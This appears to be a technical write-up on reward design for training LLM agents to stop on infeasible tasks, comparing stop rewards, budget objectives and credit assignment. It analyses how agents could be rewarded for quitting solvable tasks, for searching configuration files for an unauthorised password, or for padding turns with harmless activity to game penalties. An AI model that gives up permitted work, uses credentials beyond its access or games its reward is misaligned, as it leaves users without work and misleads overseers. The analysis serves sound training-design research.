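The latency cost is

lc_o(k) = 1 − 1 / (1 + e^(k − o))

The latency cost rises from near 0 to near 1 and passes 0.5 at k = o. With o = 7, it is 0.12 for an alarm after five posts, 0.5 after seven and 0.88 after nine. When late detection has severe consequences, Losada and Crestani recommend setting c_tp equal to c_fn, so that a very late alarm receives the same penalty as no alarm.

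Two changes make the formula suitable for a stop reward. The first is a higher c_fp. Losada and Crestani suggest a c_fn of 1 and a c_fp equal to the share of positive cases, which is small in their data, so that a system can't score well by never raising an alarm. But with these weights, an agent in training can score well by stopping on every task. If 10% of tasks are infeasible and c_fp is 0.1, an agent that always stops immediately has an average error of about 0.09, while one that never stops has an error of 0.10. In the migration reward, an agent that aborts a feasible task loses the reward of 1 for success, which is much more than 0.1.

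The other change concerns the starting point of the count. ERDE counts from the first post. In the version of the migration where the evidence appears only at turn 30, an agent that stops at turn 31 would incur almost the full latency cost with o = 20, although it reacted at once. For an agent, k should be the detection delay d, counted from t*. The stop reward on an infeasible task is then

r(d) = 0.3 / (1 + e^(d − o))

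and it is 0 for any stop before t* and for any stop on a solvable task. The table compares this with the flat reward and with a reward that halves every five turns.

| Stop on the read-only account | Delay d | Flat 0.3, c = 0.005 | ERDE-style, o = 5, c = 0 | Halving every 5 turns, c = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn 9 | 1 | 0.255 | 0.295 | 0.300 |
| Turn 11 | 3 | 0.245 | 0.264 | 0.227 |
| Turn 13 | 5 | 0.235 | 0.150 | 0.172 |
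| Turn 18 | 10 | 0.210 | 0.002 | 0.086 |
| Turn 25 | 17 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.033 |
| Turn 40 | 32 | 0.100 | 0.000 | 0.004 |

The ERDE-style curve leaves room for a confirming check or two and then drops steeply. That suits an agent that already stops at about the right time, but it is a poor choice at the start of training, when agents tend to continue long after t*. Nearly all of their stops would fall on the curve's flat tail, where stopping at turn 25 and stopping at turn 40 both earn nothing. The halving reward is still higher for the stop at turn 25, so training can reinforce stopping earlier.

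With a step cost of c = 0, a failed attempt at a solvable task loses no reward, so any chance of success makes an attempt worthwhile. However, a decaying stop reward alone encourages the agent to react to evidence quickly but not to look for it, because t* depends on when the agent looks up the cause. An agent that retries the write until turn 30, reads the permission record only then and stops at turn 31 has a delay of 1 and earns the full 0.3, the same as an agent that read the record at turn 8. A fallback rule that sets t* after three identical refusals partly fixes this, and a small step cost fixes the rest. With c = 0.001, the agent that read the record at turn 8 earns 0.291 and the one that read it at turn 30 earns 0.269, while the break-even success rate on the solvable migration rises only to 4%.

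The size of the stop reward r matters less for timing than for tasks wrongly labeled infeasible. After t*, an agent that keeps trying permitted actions earns nothing, so even an r of 0.05 makes stopping the better choice. But Cheng and colleagues found that some tasks labeled infeasible can be done. On such a task, an r of 0.3 makes quitting better than trying when the agent succeeds less than about 30% of the time, and an r of 0.9 would raise that threshold to about 90%.

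### When group scoring overrides the amounts

All of these break-even points assume that training responds to the size of a reward. GRPO does so only in part, because it divides by the group's standard deviation. If one run of eight stops and earns 0.3 and the other seven fail and earn 0, the run that stopped gets an advantage of +2.65 and each failed run gets −0.38. The advantages would be the same if stopping had earned 0.01.

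*EchoSpec* (2026) trains search agents with a reward of +1 for a correct answer, −λ for a wrong one, and 0 for abstaining on a question that has an answer. On these questions, answering therefore has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the probability of being right exceeds λ/(1 + λ). For λ = 0.1 this threshold is 9%, but with GRPO's usual scaling, the models abstained on 61–79% of answerable questions within 50 training steps.

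A small calculation suggests why. Suppose the agent answers a question correctly 15% of the time, again with λ = 0.1. It should attempt the question, because an attempt earns 0.065 on average and abstaining earns 0. In a group with one abstention and seven attempts, all seven attempts fail 32% of the time. The abstention then earns only 0.1 more than each failure, but dividing by the standard deviation gives it an advantage of +2.65. Its advantage is −0.14 when one attempt succeeds and −0.40 when two do. Over many groups the abstention's advantage averages about +0.66, so training reinforces the worse choice. Without the division, the average is −0.06, and training correctly discourages abstaining.

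*EchoSpec* therefore subtracts the group mean and leaves out the division. *Long-MDR* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which trains agents for web research with images, does much the same for a different reason. Its grading model's scores vary slightly from one grading to the next, and dividing by a tiny standard deviation would magnify those differences. In its method, two runs with rewards of 0.80 and 0.30 have advantages of +0.50 and −0.50, while two runs whose rewards differ by 0.02 have advantages of only ±0.02. Without a method like this, the chosen values of r and c will have little influence on groups in which every attempt fails.

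### Prices for actions with side effects

A step cost c penalises reading a permission record as much as deleting a table. Liu, Zhang and colleagues stress that an agent's decisive actions are often irreversible, so recognising the problem afterwards does not undo the damage. They also point out that an agent may discover the reason to stop only by using tools. The trainer should therefore set the penalty according to the action, with a small penalty for looking and a large one for irreversible actions. Raising c would discourage the permission check as much as the deletion.

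The penalty for a forbidden action should exceed what the agent could gain from it. At turn 9, the migration agent can stop for a reward of about 0.3 or search configuration files for another account's password. If the search works, with probability q, the agent completes the migration for a reward of 1, and otherwise it stops for about 0.3. Ignoring the small step costs, searching is worth about 0.7q more than stopping at once. A penalty just above 0.07 deters the agent when q is 10%, but the trainer doesn't know q, and only a penalty above 0.7 deters it in every case. If the monitoring program notices only half of the searches, the penalty has to double to above 1.4.

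Withholding reward for unauthorized success is more reliable than raising the penalty on each step. If the checker gives no credit for a migration completed with a password the agent was not allowed to use, the agent gains nothing by searching for the password, and a small penalty per step is enough to make stopping the better choice. This requires a checker that examines how the agent reached the final state.

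Tang, Zhang and colleagues punish a different offence more harshly, giving the whole run a reward of 0 if the agent makes more than one tool call in any round. No success can outweigh this penalty, but once an agent has broken the rule, nothing it does later can change its reward. Under a similar rule in the migration, an agent that searched for a password at turn 10 would have no further reason to avoid a second search or to stop. A separate penalty for each such action preserves both incentives, because every further search lowers the reward and the agent can still earn the reward for stopping.

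The penalty for a step should also depend on the circumstances. Switching the application to the new tables at turn 34 is hard to reverse, but the task requires it. The switch should carry a high penalty if the agent has not yet checked the copied records, and no penalty if it has. Stopping can also leave things in a bad state. If an administrator withdraws write access at turn 13, some batches of records are already in the new tables, and the agent can no longer remove them. A report that lists the copied batches lets a colleague continue safely, so the trainer might withhold part of the stop reward if the report omits them.

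### Stop rewards in trained agents

Several groups have trained models with a reward for giving up. Most of this work concerns questions rather than tasks with a known t*, and the designers had to decide for which questions to give the reward without knowing which were infeasible.

*BAPO* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) trains search agents that may use the search tool up to three times per question. An answer of "I don't know" earns 0.5, but only if none of the eight runs in the group answers correctly. In the same paper, a 7-billion-parameter model rewarded only for correct answers improved from 41% to 51% accuracy, while its rate of "I don't know" answers fell from 19% to 4%.

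The group condition lowers the incentive to quit but does not remove it. Suppose one run says "I don't know" while the other seven try, each succeeding with probability p. Ignoring partial credit, "I don't know" earns 0.5 × (1 − p)^7 on average and an attempt earns p, so quitting earns more when p is below about 15%. If the 0.5 were unconditional, this threshold would be 50%. With the condition, the threshold rises as more runs give up, to about 23% if only three other runs try and 50% if none do. So once a model starts to give up on a hard question, giving up becomes more rewarding. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026), a theoretical paper, lists an "abstention trap" among the problems that earlier training efforts ran into.

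To prevent such a spiral, Liu, Yin and colleagues add what they call a modulator, which switches the reward off in two situations. Early in training the reward is active only when fewer than 5% of answers are "I don't know". It becomes fully active once accuracy on a validation set has stopped rising. Even then it stays off for questions where the eight runs give at least four different answers, on the assumption that the model is still exploring. Results for a 3-billion-parameter model show what each part contributes:

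| Training reward | Accuracy | "I don't know" rate |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 45.1% | 0% |
| Full method | 44.8% | 16.8% |
| Without the check for different answers | 43.3% | 20.4% |
| Without the modulator | 37.8% | 35.2% |
| Fixed 0.5 for every "I don't know" | 30.6% | 53.1% |

The fixed reward lowered accuracy by about a third. The full method kept nearly all of the accuracy, but its refusals were not always justified, since the model trained only for correct answers could answer about a quarter of the questions that the full method declined. The agent also gets the same 0.5 reward for stopping after one search or three, and no term in the reward depends on when the evidence ran out.

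Other designs vary the amount by question. *CalibraRL* (2026) counts the right and wrong answers in a group of runs and gives a larger reward for abstaining when the answers are less reliable, and a negative one when they are reliable. If every run abstains, they all get a default reward of 0, so the model learns nothing from the group and can stay stuck always abstaining. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) measures the success rate on each question beforehand, using a version of the model that cannot abstain, so abstaining more often does not raise the reward for it. The base reward for refusing is 1 minus an adjusted success rate, so refusing a question that the model gets right 10% of the time earns roughly 0.9 before a further penalty. Neither design varies the amount by turn, and both share the weakness of rewards based on failure forecasts.

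The same applies to CaRL, a method from a paper that shares its main title, *Knowing When to Quit*, with Davidov and colleagues' paper. Guan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) give +1 for a correct solution, 0 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong solution, so refusing is better whenever the model succeeds less than half the time. They train on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target value.

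With this reward alone, the 8-billion-parameter model still gave a wrong answer on 99% of the puzzles it did not solve. The researchers attribute this to the rarity of refusals during training, but that explanation is incomplete, because the untrained model refused on 14% of the test puzzles. To address this, they copied every failed attempt, replaced its final answer with a refusal and a short summary, and added the copy to the training data with a reward of 0. Wrong answers then fell to 7% of unsolved puzzles, and accuracy rose from 59.7% to 61.0%. On Sudoku, which the models had not trained on, the 8-billion-parameter model kept its accuracy, but the 14-billion-parameter model dropped from 50.8% to 44.9%.

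CaRL rewards stopping but has no term for timing. The copied examples may even teach late stopping, since each one contains the complete failed attempt before the refusal. In the migration, such an example would contain 40 turns of refused writes followed by an honest report. Still, the trained model's responses to the hardest puzzles were about 13% shorter than those of the model trained without the copied examples (6,156 tokens against 7,042), so it stopped somewhat earlier without being rewarded for it. The trained model can also give up on solvable tasks. In one of the paper's examples, it declines a puzzle with a target of 151 and reports that it found no valid expression, although the paper lists a correct solution.

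Abdelaziz and colleagues include 1,122 tasks in their training set that the available tools cannot help with, about 8% of the total. On these, the reward is 1 if the model makes no tool call and 0 otherwise, so a model that makes one call, learns that the task is infeasible and stops gets the same 0 as one that continues to the limit. This works when the list of tools shows before turn 1 that the task is infeasible, but on the read-only account it would penalize the model for checking its permissions.

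Long-MDR (Tang, Zhang and colleagues) instead discourages agents from giving up too soon by subtracting 0.10 from the reward for an unsuccessful run with fewer than three tool calls. But the reward cannot fall below 0, and a completely wrong answer already scores 0, so the penalty affects only answers that earned partial credit, for example by lowering 0.3 to 0.2. It also does not address runs that go on too long, where most of the waste seems to lie, since failed runs used more tool calls on average than successful ones at every training step plotted in the paper. The separate deductions for repeated searches and for reasoning that goes in circles cannot take the reward below 0 either.

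These rewards would score three runs with the read-only account as follows. The last row uses the staged reward with the halving stop reward and c = 0.001, a combination none of these researchers tested.

| Reward | Stop with a report at turn 9 | Stop with a report at turn 40 | Failure at turn 40 without a stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Yin and colleagues, with the reward active | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
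| Guan and colleagues | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Abdelaziz and colleagues | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tang, Yang and colleagues | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tang, Zhang and colleagues | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Staged reward with timing | 0.291 | −0.036 | −0.040 |

In the staged reward, a stop at turn 40 earns hardly more than no stop, so an agent that stops only at the very end would get almost no encouragement. A trainer could start with a slower decay, for example halving the reward every 15 turns, and shorten that interval as the stops move closer to t*.

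## Rewards for agents given a budget

The staged reward applies the same per-step penalty on every run. Users often set a limit for each task instead, such as 20 turns for a quick fix or 40 for a migration. An agent trained with one fixed penalty cannot respond to such a limit, so some trainers tell the agent its budget during training and make the reward depend on how much of it the agent uses. But most of the reward formulas in use give the agent no reason to stop early on an infeasible task, even if it handles budgets well.

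### Putting the budget into the task

Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026), in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, compare ten such formulas in one training set-up. They start from the usual description of an agent's task, in which the environment is in some state, the agent acts, and the state changes. To each state they add a number b, the budget that remains. After each action,

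new b = b − cost of the action

The budget can be measured in turns, calls to an app's interface, or tokens. A turn counts as 1 however much the agent does in it. A token budget counts everything the model writes, including its reasoning, but not the environment's replies.

The opening prompt states the total budget B in plain words, and the environment adds the remaining budget to each reply. Once the agent has gone over budget, the message states that nothing remains and how far over the agent is. The agent still has to estimate how much more budget it needs to finish the task, and the models that Lin and colleagues tested usually underestimated this amount.

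For each group of eight training runs, the trainer draws one task and, independently, one of six budgets, so it compares runs that had the same limit. For the larger model, the budgets are 10, 15, 18, 22, 25 and 29 turns, which Lamb and colleagues took from the turn counts of a model trained on success alone. The update uses Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that subtracts the group's mean reward but does not divide by the standard deviation or the length of the run.

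Under nine of the ten formulas, a training run may continue past its budget. The larger model can take up to 40 turns on a coding task even though its largest training budget is 29. Without that margin, the agent would never exceed its budget in training, so it could not learn from a penalty for doing so.

### Ten formulas

In the table, R is 1 if the agent completes the task and 0 otherwise, and x is the share of the budget that the run used, so x = 1 at the limit. The term (x − 1)⁺ is the amount by which x exceeds 1, or zero if it doesn't. The function sig(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at z = 0.

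| Objective | Return for the run |
|---|---|
| Trunc | R, with the run cut off at the budget |
| Gate | R if x ≤ 1, otherwise 0 |
| Gate-Neg | R if x ≤ 1, otherwise −1 |
| Linear-Cost | R − min(1, x/2) |
| Sigmoid | R − sig(2(x − 1)) |
| Sigmoid-Gate | R + 1 − 2·sig(2(x − 1)⁺) |
| Linear-Mag | R − 0.5·min(1, (x − 1)⁺) |
| Exp-Mag | R·e^(−2(x − 1)⁺) |
| Rate | R, minus a price Λ if x > 1 |
| Dual | R − 0.5·min(1, (x − 1)⁺), minus a price Λ if x > 1 |

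Linear-Cost and Sigmoid reduce the return from the first turn. The other eight rewards don't change it until the budget runs out. Under Gate, a run that exceeds the budget earns 0, the same as a failure within budget, while under Gate-Neg it earns less than a failure within budget. Sigmoid-Gate, Linear-Mag and Exp-Mag lower the return gradually as the overrun grows.

Rate and Dual learn a separate multiplier Λ for each budget during training. Both are derived from the problem of maximizing success while letting at most 5% of runs at each budget overspend. With a single limit for all budgets, the agent could overspend often on tight budgets and make up for it on generous ones. After each update, the trainer measures the share of runs at each budget that overspent, then raises or lowers Λ in proportion to how far that share is above or below 5%. If half the runs at a budget of 10 turns overspend,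 the larger model's Λ for that budget rises by 0.06 × 0.45 = 0.027. At that rate, it reaches Dual's cap of 0.5 in about 19 updates. If no run overspends, Λ falls by only 0.003 per update.

Dual needs both of its penalties because comparing runs within a group can cancel either one. If all eight runs exceed the budget, they all receive the penalty Λ, which drops out when the trainer subtracts the mean, so only the size of each overrun separates them. If only some runs exceed the budget, Λ separates them from the rest, however small their overruns are. The caps ensure that a success over budget never scores below a failure within it.

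### Success within the budget

Lamb and colleagues trained Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters on two environments. AppWorld is a set of everyday digital tasks that an agent completes by writing Python code that calls simulated apps. BabyAI is a grid of rooms and objects that the agent explores through text. They trained a separate agent for each combination of model, environment and kind of budget, which gives eight settings.

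They report two measures at each budget. Budget utility is the share of runs that complete the task without overspending. Natural compliance is the share of runs that end within the budget, successfully or not, when nothing cuts them off.

Telling a model its budget was not enough to keep it within that budget. With a budget of 36 turns, the untrained 9B model completed 37% of AppWorld tasks within budget, and the 4B model completed 19%. Under token budgets, the untrained 9B model exceeded its budget in more than half of its runs. Training on success alone raised the success rate, but the resulting agent's usage was about the same whatever budget the prompt stated.

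The next table gives budget utility across the eight settings. Mean regret is the average gap, in percentage points, between an objective and the best objective at the same budget.

| Objective | Best at a budget | Within 2 points of the best | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual | 10.8% | 38.8% | 2.92 |
| Gate | 12.4% | 39.8% | 3.33 |
| Linear-Cost | 11.6% | 39.3% | 3.75 |
| Sigmoid-Gate | 20.1% | 36.9% | 3.82 |
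| Sigmoid | 14.0% | 39.2% | 4.31 |
| Exp-Mag | 7.8% | 22.9% | 4.32 |
| Gate-Neg | 16.1% | 26.0% | 6.00 |
| Rate | 3.1% | 26.0% | 7.46 |
| Trunc | 6.6% | 20.5% | 7.56 |
| Linear-Mag | 3.1% | 6.5% | 14.01 |

Gate-Neg generally had the highest natural compliance, but its regret was nearly twice Gate's. Lamb and colleagues suggest that the penalty of −1 makes the agent hesitant near the limit, so it gives up some tasks it could have finished in time.

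Gate and Trunc both reward only success within the budget, but they treat the turns past it differently. Under Gate, a run that exceeds the budget stays in the training data. If another run in its group succeeds in time, training makes everything the first run did less likely, including the turns past the limit. Trunc deletes those turns, so the agent never learns from them. A hard limit, such as the 40 turns in the migration, works like Trunc. A trainer could instead state a budget of 25 or 30 turns and let the run continue to 40.

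Agents trained with Gate, Sigmoid-Gate or Dual also combined more app calls into each turn when they had fewer turns. They made about 1.9 calls per turn with a 10-turn budget and about 1.5 or 1.6 with 32 turns. The agent trained on success alone made about one call per turn at any budget, even though its prompt contained the same advice to combine calls. The stronger objectives kept their advantage at AppWorld budgets that the agents had not trained on. With turn budgets, they also kept it on harder AppWorld tasks with unfamiliar apps and on ASTRA, a separate benchmark of personal-assistant tasks.

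The ranking of the leading objectives is much less certain, because most of the comparisons rest on a single training run each. When Lamb and colleagues repeated the training for two objectives, the three Linear-Mag runs differed by around ten points at intermediate budgets, and the Sigmoid-Gate runs by a few points. Sigmoid-Gate still generally beat Linear-Mag, but the 0.4-point gap between Dual and Gate is too small to prefer one over the other.

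### What the formulas pay on the read-only account

Suppose the migration agent has a stated budget of 40 turns and a read-only account. R is 0 whatever the agent does, so only the spending terms remain. Stopping at turn 9 gives x = 0.225, and stopping at turn 40 gives x = 1. The last column assumes that the trainer lets the run continue to turn 80, twice the budget.

| Objective | Stop at turn 9 | Stop at turn 40 | Still running at turn 80 |
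|---|---|---|---|
| Success only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Trunc | 0 | 0 | cut off at turn 40 |
| Gate | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Exp-Mag | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gate-Neg | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Linear-Mag | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Sigmoid-Gate | 0 | 0 | −0.76 |
| Rate | 0 | 0 | 0 to −1, depending on Λ |
| Dual | 0 | 0 | −0.5 to −1, depending on Λ |
| Linear-Cost | −0.11 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Sigmoid | −0.18 | −0.5 | −0.88 |

Only Linear-Cost and Sigmoid give a higher reward for stopping at turn 9 than at turn 40. Gate-Neg, Linear-Mag, Sigmoid-Gate, Rate and Dual can train an agent to stop by turn 40, but they give the same reward for stopping anywhere between turn 9 and turn 40. On a task that nobody can complete, Gate, Exp-Mag and Trunc do not train an agent to stop even by turn 40.

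Lamb and colleagues make a related point in their analysis of Dual. If no run in a group overspends, both penalties vanish and the group trains the agent on task success alone, whatever the penalty weight has become. On an infeasible task, every advantage is then zero, and their trainer discards the group.

Linear-Cost gives a usable signal. If one run in a group of eight stops at turn 9 and the other seven continue to turn 40, the mean return is −0.45, so the run that stops early has an advantage of +0.34 and the others have −0.05 each. Dr. GRPO does not rescale these advantages, so they stay in proportion to the 31 turns saved.

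This signal has the side effect of any step cost. Linear-Cost amounts to a cost of 1/(2B) per turn, or 0.0125 with a budget of 40. On the smaller, solvable migration (20 turns for a success, 40 for a failure), quitting at once then pays whenever the agent's success rate is below 39%. Under Sigmoid the figure is about 30%. The break-even point for Linear-Cost hardly depends on the size of the budget. If a failed attempt uses the whole budget and a successful one uses a share f of it, an attempt beats quitting when the success rate exceeds about

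0.5 / (1.5 − f/2)

which is a third when success comes almost immediately and a half when it takes the entire budget.

The untrained models succeeded less often than that in some settings, yet Linear-Cost ranked third, so its agents evidently did not give up on most tasks. This is possibly because the untrained models rarely quit at the start, which would have left few such runs for training to reinforce. Adding infeasible tasks and a stop action would produce many more runs that quit at the start.

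### Reading the ranking

Lamb and colleagues do not describe any deliberately infeasible tasks in their training sets. In BabyAI, the agent can take actions such as turning, walking and picking up objects, but it has no action that ends the run. In AppWorld, the agent can end the run, but it is prompted to do so once it has completed the task, and it has no separate way to report that the task is impossible.

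The two measures would not have distinguished well-timed stops from late ones anyway. On the read-only account, a stop at turn 9 and a stop at turn 40 both score zero on budget utility and count as compliant under natural compliance. The ranking therefore shows which objective best teaches an agent to finish solvable tasks within a limit, and an objective that also taught timely stopping would not rank higher for it.

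These results help estimate how much pressure to stop early reduces performance on solvable tasks. Linear-Cost's mean regret is 0.8 points worse than Dual's and Sigmoid's is 1.4 points worse, and both gaps are small compared with the differences between training runs. So a mild penalty for resources used within the budget did little visible harm to success in these environments, where the agent had little opportunity to quit. Lamb and colleagues conclude more narrowly that early pressure to finish does not necessarily improve success within the budget.

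The budget-trained agents also generally used more turns and tokens on harder tasks, which is sensible if every task has a solution. But an agent that treats repeated failure as a sign of difficulty may use the most on tasks that cannot be solved.

### Paying for savings or penalizing them

Two other budget rewards treat a failed run with unused budget in different ways, because their designers were solving different problems.

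*One Policy, Any Budget* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains models to answer questions with a search engine. Its starting point is that agents trained under one fixed budget do not adapt when the budget changes. In one example, such an agent had six searches available but stopped after two and gave a wrong date. The researchers wanted one model that would verify its answers when the budget was large and use its searches carefully when it was small.

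Their reward gives 0.5 for a correct answer and smaller amounts for correct formatting and reasonable length. It then adds a bonus for saved searches:

bonus = 0.3 × (share of the group that answered correctly) × (share of the budget saved) × (efficiency among the correct runs)

The last factor is 1 for the correct run with the fewest searches in the group and 0 for the correct run with the most. Wrong answers get no bonus. Suppose the budget is five searches and three of five runs are correct, using one, two and four searches. Their bonuses are 0.14, 0.07 and 0. If only one of the five runs had been correct, the weight on savings would fall from 0.18 to 0.06, so on hard questions the reward depends almost entirely on correctness.

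To check whether stopping early did harm, Sun and colleagues compared the model with a version trained without the bonus, on about 12,000 questions with five searches allowed. The model trained with the bonus answered 417 questions that the other version missed, and missed 77 that the other version answered correctly. It stopped before using all five searches in only 41 of those 77. These 41 cases resemble false aborts, although the model gave a wrong answer instead of reporting that it could not find one.

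When the searchable documents don't contain the answer to a question, every run is wrong and gets no bonus. A run that gives up after one search therefore gets the same reward as a run that uses all five. Giving the bonus only to correct runs avoids rewarding agents for stopping too early, but it also means the design cannot reward them for stopping in time on these questions.

Xia, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Chain-of-Thought Steering for Efficient and Controllable LLM Reasoning*, go further and penalize the unused budget. They train a small controller that guides a larger reasoning model through a problem. After each step, the controller sees the share of the token budget that is left, chooses a strategy such as "check" or "conclude", and writes the opening words of the next step. If w is the share of the budget left at the end, negative after an overrun, the reward is

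correct answer: 1 + 0.5·min(w, 0)

wrong answer: −0.5·|w|

with no penalty within 10% of the limit. A correct answer loses nothing for leaving budget unused. A wrong answer loses more the further the run ends from the limit, on either side.

If the only penalty is for overspending, the controller can avoid it by ending the reasoning early on a question it has not solved. The penalty for unused budget discourages this, and the experiments suggest that it worked. On AIME24, a small set of competition problems, a controller trained without this penalty used only about 5,500 tokens when it had roughly 10,000, and got 47% right. One trained with it used about 8,200 tokens and got 60% right. At the tightest budget, where little could go unused, the two versions scored about the same.

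The next table applies these designs to a 40-turn budget. It shows how much the reward changes if a run ends at turn 9 instead of turn 40.

| Design | The run succeeds | The run fails |
|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | up to +0.23 | 0 |
| Xia and colleagues | 0 | −0.39 |
| Linear-Cost | +0.39 | +0.39 |
| Gate | 0 | 0 |

When an agent stops promptly on the read-only account, the formula of Xia and colleagues subtracts from its reward exactly the amount that Linear-Cost adds. An agent trained on such tasks with their formula would learn to use up its turns before admitting failure. This penalty is not a flaw in their experiments, which used problems with known answers. But even on those problems, unused budget is an imperfect sign that an agent gave up too soon. On one science benchmark, they found that the unguided models' wrong attempts tended to run longer than the correct ones.

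If the trainer has labels for infeasible tasks, it can apply the penalty for unused budget only to solvable ones. Suppose a failed run on a solvable task loses 0.5 times the unused share of its budget, while infeasible tasks use the stop reward from the staged design, which gives nothing for a stop before t*. An agent that quits at turn 7, before the permission check, gets 0 on the read-only account and −0.41 on the solvable twin. An agent that waits for the check can get about 0.3 on the read-only account and up to 1 on the twin. Unlike a per-step penalty, this penalty makes quitting a solvable task early worse than failing after using the full budget. However, an agent that expects to fail does best to fill the remaining turns with harmless activity. Nobody has tested this combination.

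### Whether the agent needs a running count

The studies disagree about whether an agent needs to see its remaining budget. Sun and colleagues showed their agent how many searches it had left during the first 100 of 500 training steps, then told it only the total. The trained model did no better when they restored the count, while a model that had seen the count throughout training did worse without it. But Xia and colleagues found that their controller's token use no longer followed the budget when they removed the remaining budget from its input or replaced it with a random percentage.

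The difference may come from the units. A model can count five searches in its own transcript but can't easily count thousands of tokens, and counting forty turns falls between the two in difficulty. The environment already tracks the turn number, so displaying it adds little overhead and removes a possible source of error. Lamb and colleagues did not test the agents without this display.

### Budgets that make a task infeasible

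Randomly pairing tasks with budgets is likely to give some tasks too small a budget. Suppose the agent has 10 turns for the smaller migration, which needs 20. It can stop at turn 9, or ignore the limit and finish at turn 20.

Gate-Neg gives 0 for stopping and −1 for finishing late, so it is the only one of the ten objectives that clearly favours stopping. Gate gives 0 for either. Most of the others favour finishing late. Linear-Mag gives 0.5 for it, Sigmoid-Gate 0.24 and Exp-Mag 0.14, and all three give 0 for stopping. Linear-Cost gives 0 for finishing late and −0.45 for stopping. Rate and Dual also favour finishing late until their prices reach the cap, after which both choices get 0. The right ranking depends on the user. If the budget is a preference, a late migration is better than none, but if the run will end at turn 10 regardless, the agent should have stopped and reported.

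In *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models*, Liu, Tian and colleagues (2026) give the agent a budget in money and each tool a price per call. The reward is the quality of the answer if the total cost stays within the budget and zero otherwise, the same hard gate as in Gate. They decided against training agents on this reward because the arguments an agent can write for each tool are endlessly varied, so exploration takes a lot of trial and error, and real calls during training cost money. Tools and prices also change from task to task, so what an agent learned in training may be out of date.

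They instead use a planner while the agent works. Before each call, a learned simulator plays out the rest of the agent's plan as if every call succeeded. The planner then adds up the calls, counting each at its price divided by its estimated chance of working, so a call that costs 5 and has a 10% chance of working counts as 50. If the total is too high for the remaining budget, the planner blocks the call and shows the agent the forecast. GPT-4.1 mini solved 31% of tasks within budget with prices in the prompt and 64% with the planner.

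Their figures also imply that about 18% of the test tasks had no known solution within the budget. An agent scores zero on those tasks no matter how much it spends. In principle the planner could identify some of them, because a call that almost never works looks unaffordable. But Liu, Tian and colleagues measured only success and spending, not whether agents stopped on those tasks.

For training with a stop reward, the label "infeasible" has to apply to a task and a budget together. A known solution that is longer than the budget doesn't prove the task infeasible, because the agents that Lamb and colleagues trained did more work per turn when the budget was tight. The full migration needs at least 26 turns, because the agent can copy only one of the 25 batches per turn and then has to switch the application over. A budget of 20 turns therefore makes it infeasible, and t* is the turn at which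 the agent has learned both the number of batches and the one-per-turn rule. The same migration with a budget of 40 can serve as the solvable twin. The trainer should also include short tasks with a budget of 20, or the agent can learn to stop whenever the budget is small.

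## Giving credit to the right turn

The staged reward gives each run one score, and training then applies the same advantage to every turn of that run. When an agent is learning to stop in time, a good run and a bad one may differ in a single turn. If the trainer spreads the credit over all the other turns too, the agent learns slowly and sometimes learns the wrong thing.

### One score for 258 turns

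In the read-only account example, the flat stop reward is 0.3 and the penalty is 0.005 per step. Eight runs are identical through turn 8, where the permission record shows that the task is infeasible. Two of them stop at turn 9 and score 0.255 each. The other six keep retrying the write, stop at turn 40 and score 0.1 each. The mean is 0.139, so if the trainer subtracts the mean without rescaling, the two early runs get an advantage of +0.116 each and the six late ones get −0.039 each.

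The eight runs contain 258 turns, but only eight of those turns matter, because the choice that separated the runs came at turn 9 of each. The trainer still reinforces or discourages all 258.

If all the runs took the same actions in turns 1 to 8, the credit there cancels out, because 2 × 0.116 ≈ 6 × 0.039. But if the two prompt runs happened to read the old layout with one command instead of three, training reinforces that habit too. At turn 40 the credit has the wrong sign. Stopping there was the best choice left, since a run that never stops scores −0.2, yet the stop gets −0.039, the same as the pointless retries before it. Training therefore makes an agent that usually stops late less likely to stop at the last moment.

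### Credit as a change in value

The alternative is to give each turn credit for what it changed:

credit for a turn = reward on that turn + value after the turn − value before it

Value is the reward the agent can expect from a given point on, so a turn's credit is the change in the run's expected final score. Researchers call this change the temporal-difference error.

In the example, the expected final score is 0.139 at every point through turn 8, because a quarter of the runs stop at turn 9 and the rest stop at turn 40. Stopping at turn 9 raises the expected score to 0.255, while retrying again lowers it to 0.1, where it stays.

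| Turn | Run-level credit, prompt run | Turn-level credit, prompt run | Run-level credit, late run | Turn-level credit, late run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | +0.116 each | 0 | −0.039 each | 0 |
| 9 | +0.116 | +0.116 | −0.039 | −0.039 |
| 10–40 | – | – | −0.039 each | 0 |

The two numbers are the same as before, but now they apply only to turn 9. The credits in a run also add up to its final score minus the score expected at the start, so an agent cannot collect extra credit by adding turns that make no progress.

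### The turn that brings bad news

The permission check at turn 8 is the most useful action in the run, and it makes the expected score fall. Suppose that 60% of the migrations that look like this one are doable. A doable one succeeds at turn 20 and scores 0.9, and a read-only one ends with a stop at turn 9 and scores 0.255. Before the check, the expected score is

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.255 = 0.642

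When the record shows a read-only account, the expected score drops to 0.255, so the check gets a credit of −0.387. A trainer who applied this credit only in read-only cases would teach the agent not to check the record.

When the record shows write access, the expected score rises to 0.9 and the check gets +0.258. The two cases cancel out on average, since 0.6 × 0.258 and 0.4 × 0.387 are both about 0.155. As in Shaikh's martingale result, new information changes the expected score by zero on average if the expectations are accurate.

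An average of zero neither punishes nor encourages the check. To see whether checking is worthwhile, the trainer has to compare it with another action. For example, half of the runs could check at turn 8 while the other half retry blindly. Both groups score 0.9 on a doable task, but on a read-only account the blind runs stop at turn 40 and score 0.1. The trainer can measure each run against the average over both versions of the task, 0.611, or against the average for the version that the run faced.

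| | Write access (60%) | Read-only account (40%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final score after a check | 0.9 | 0.255 | 0.642 |
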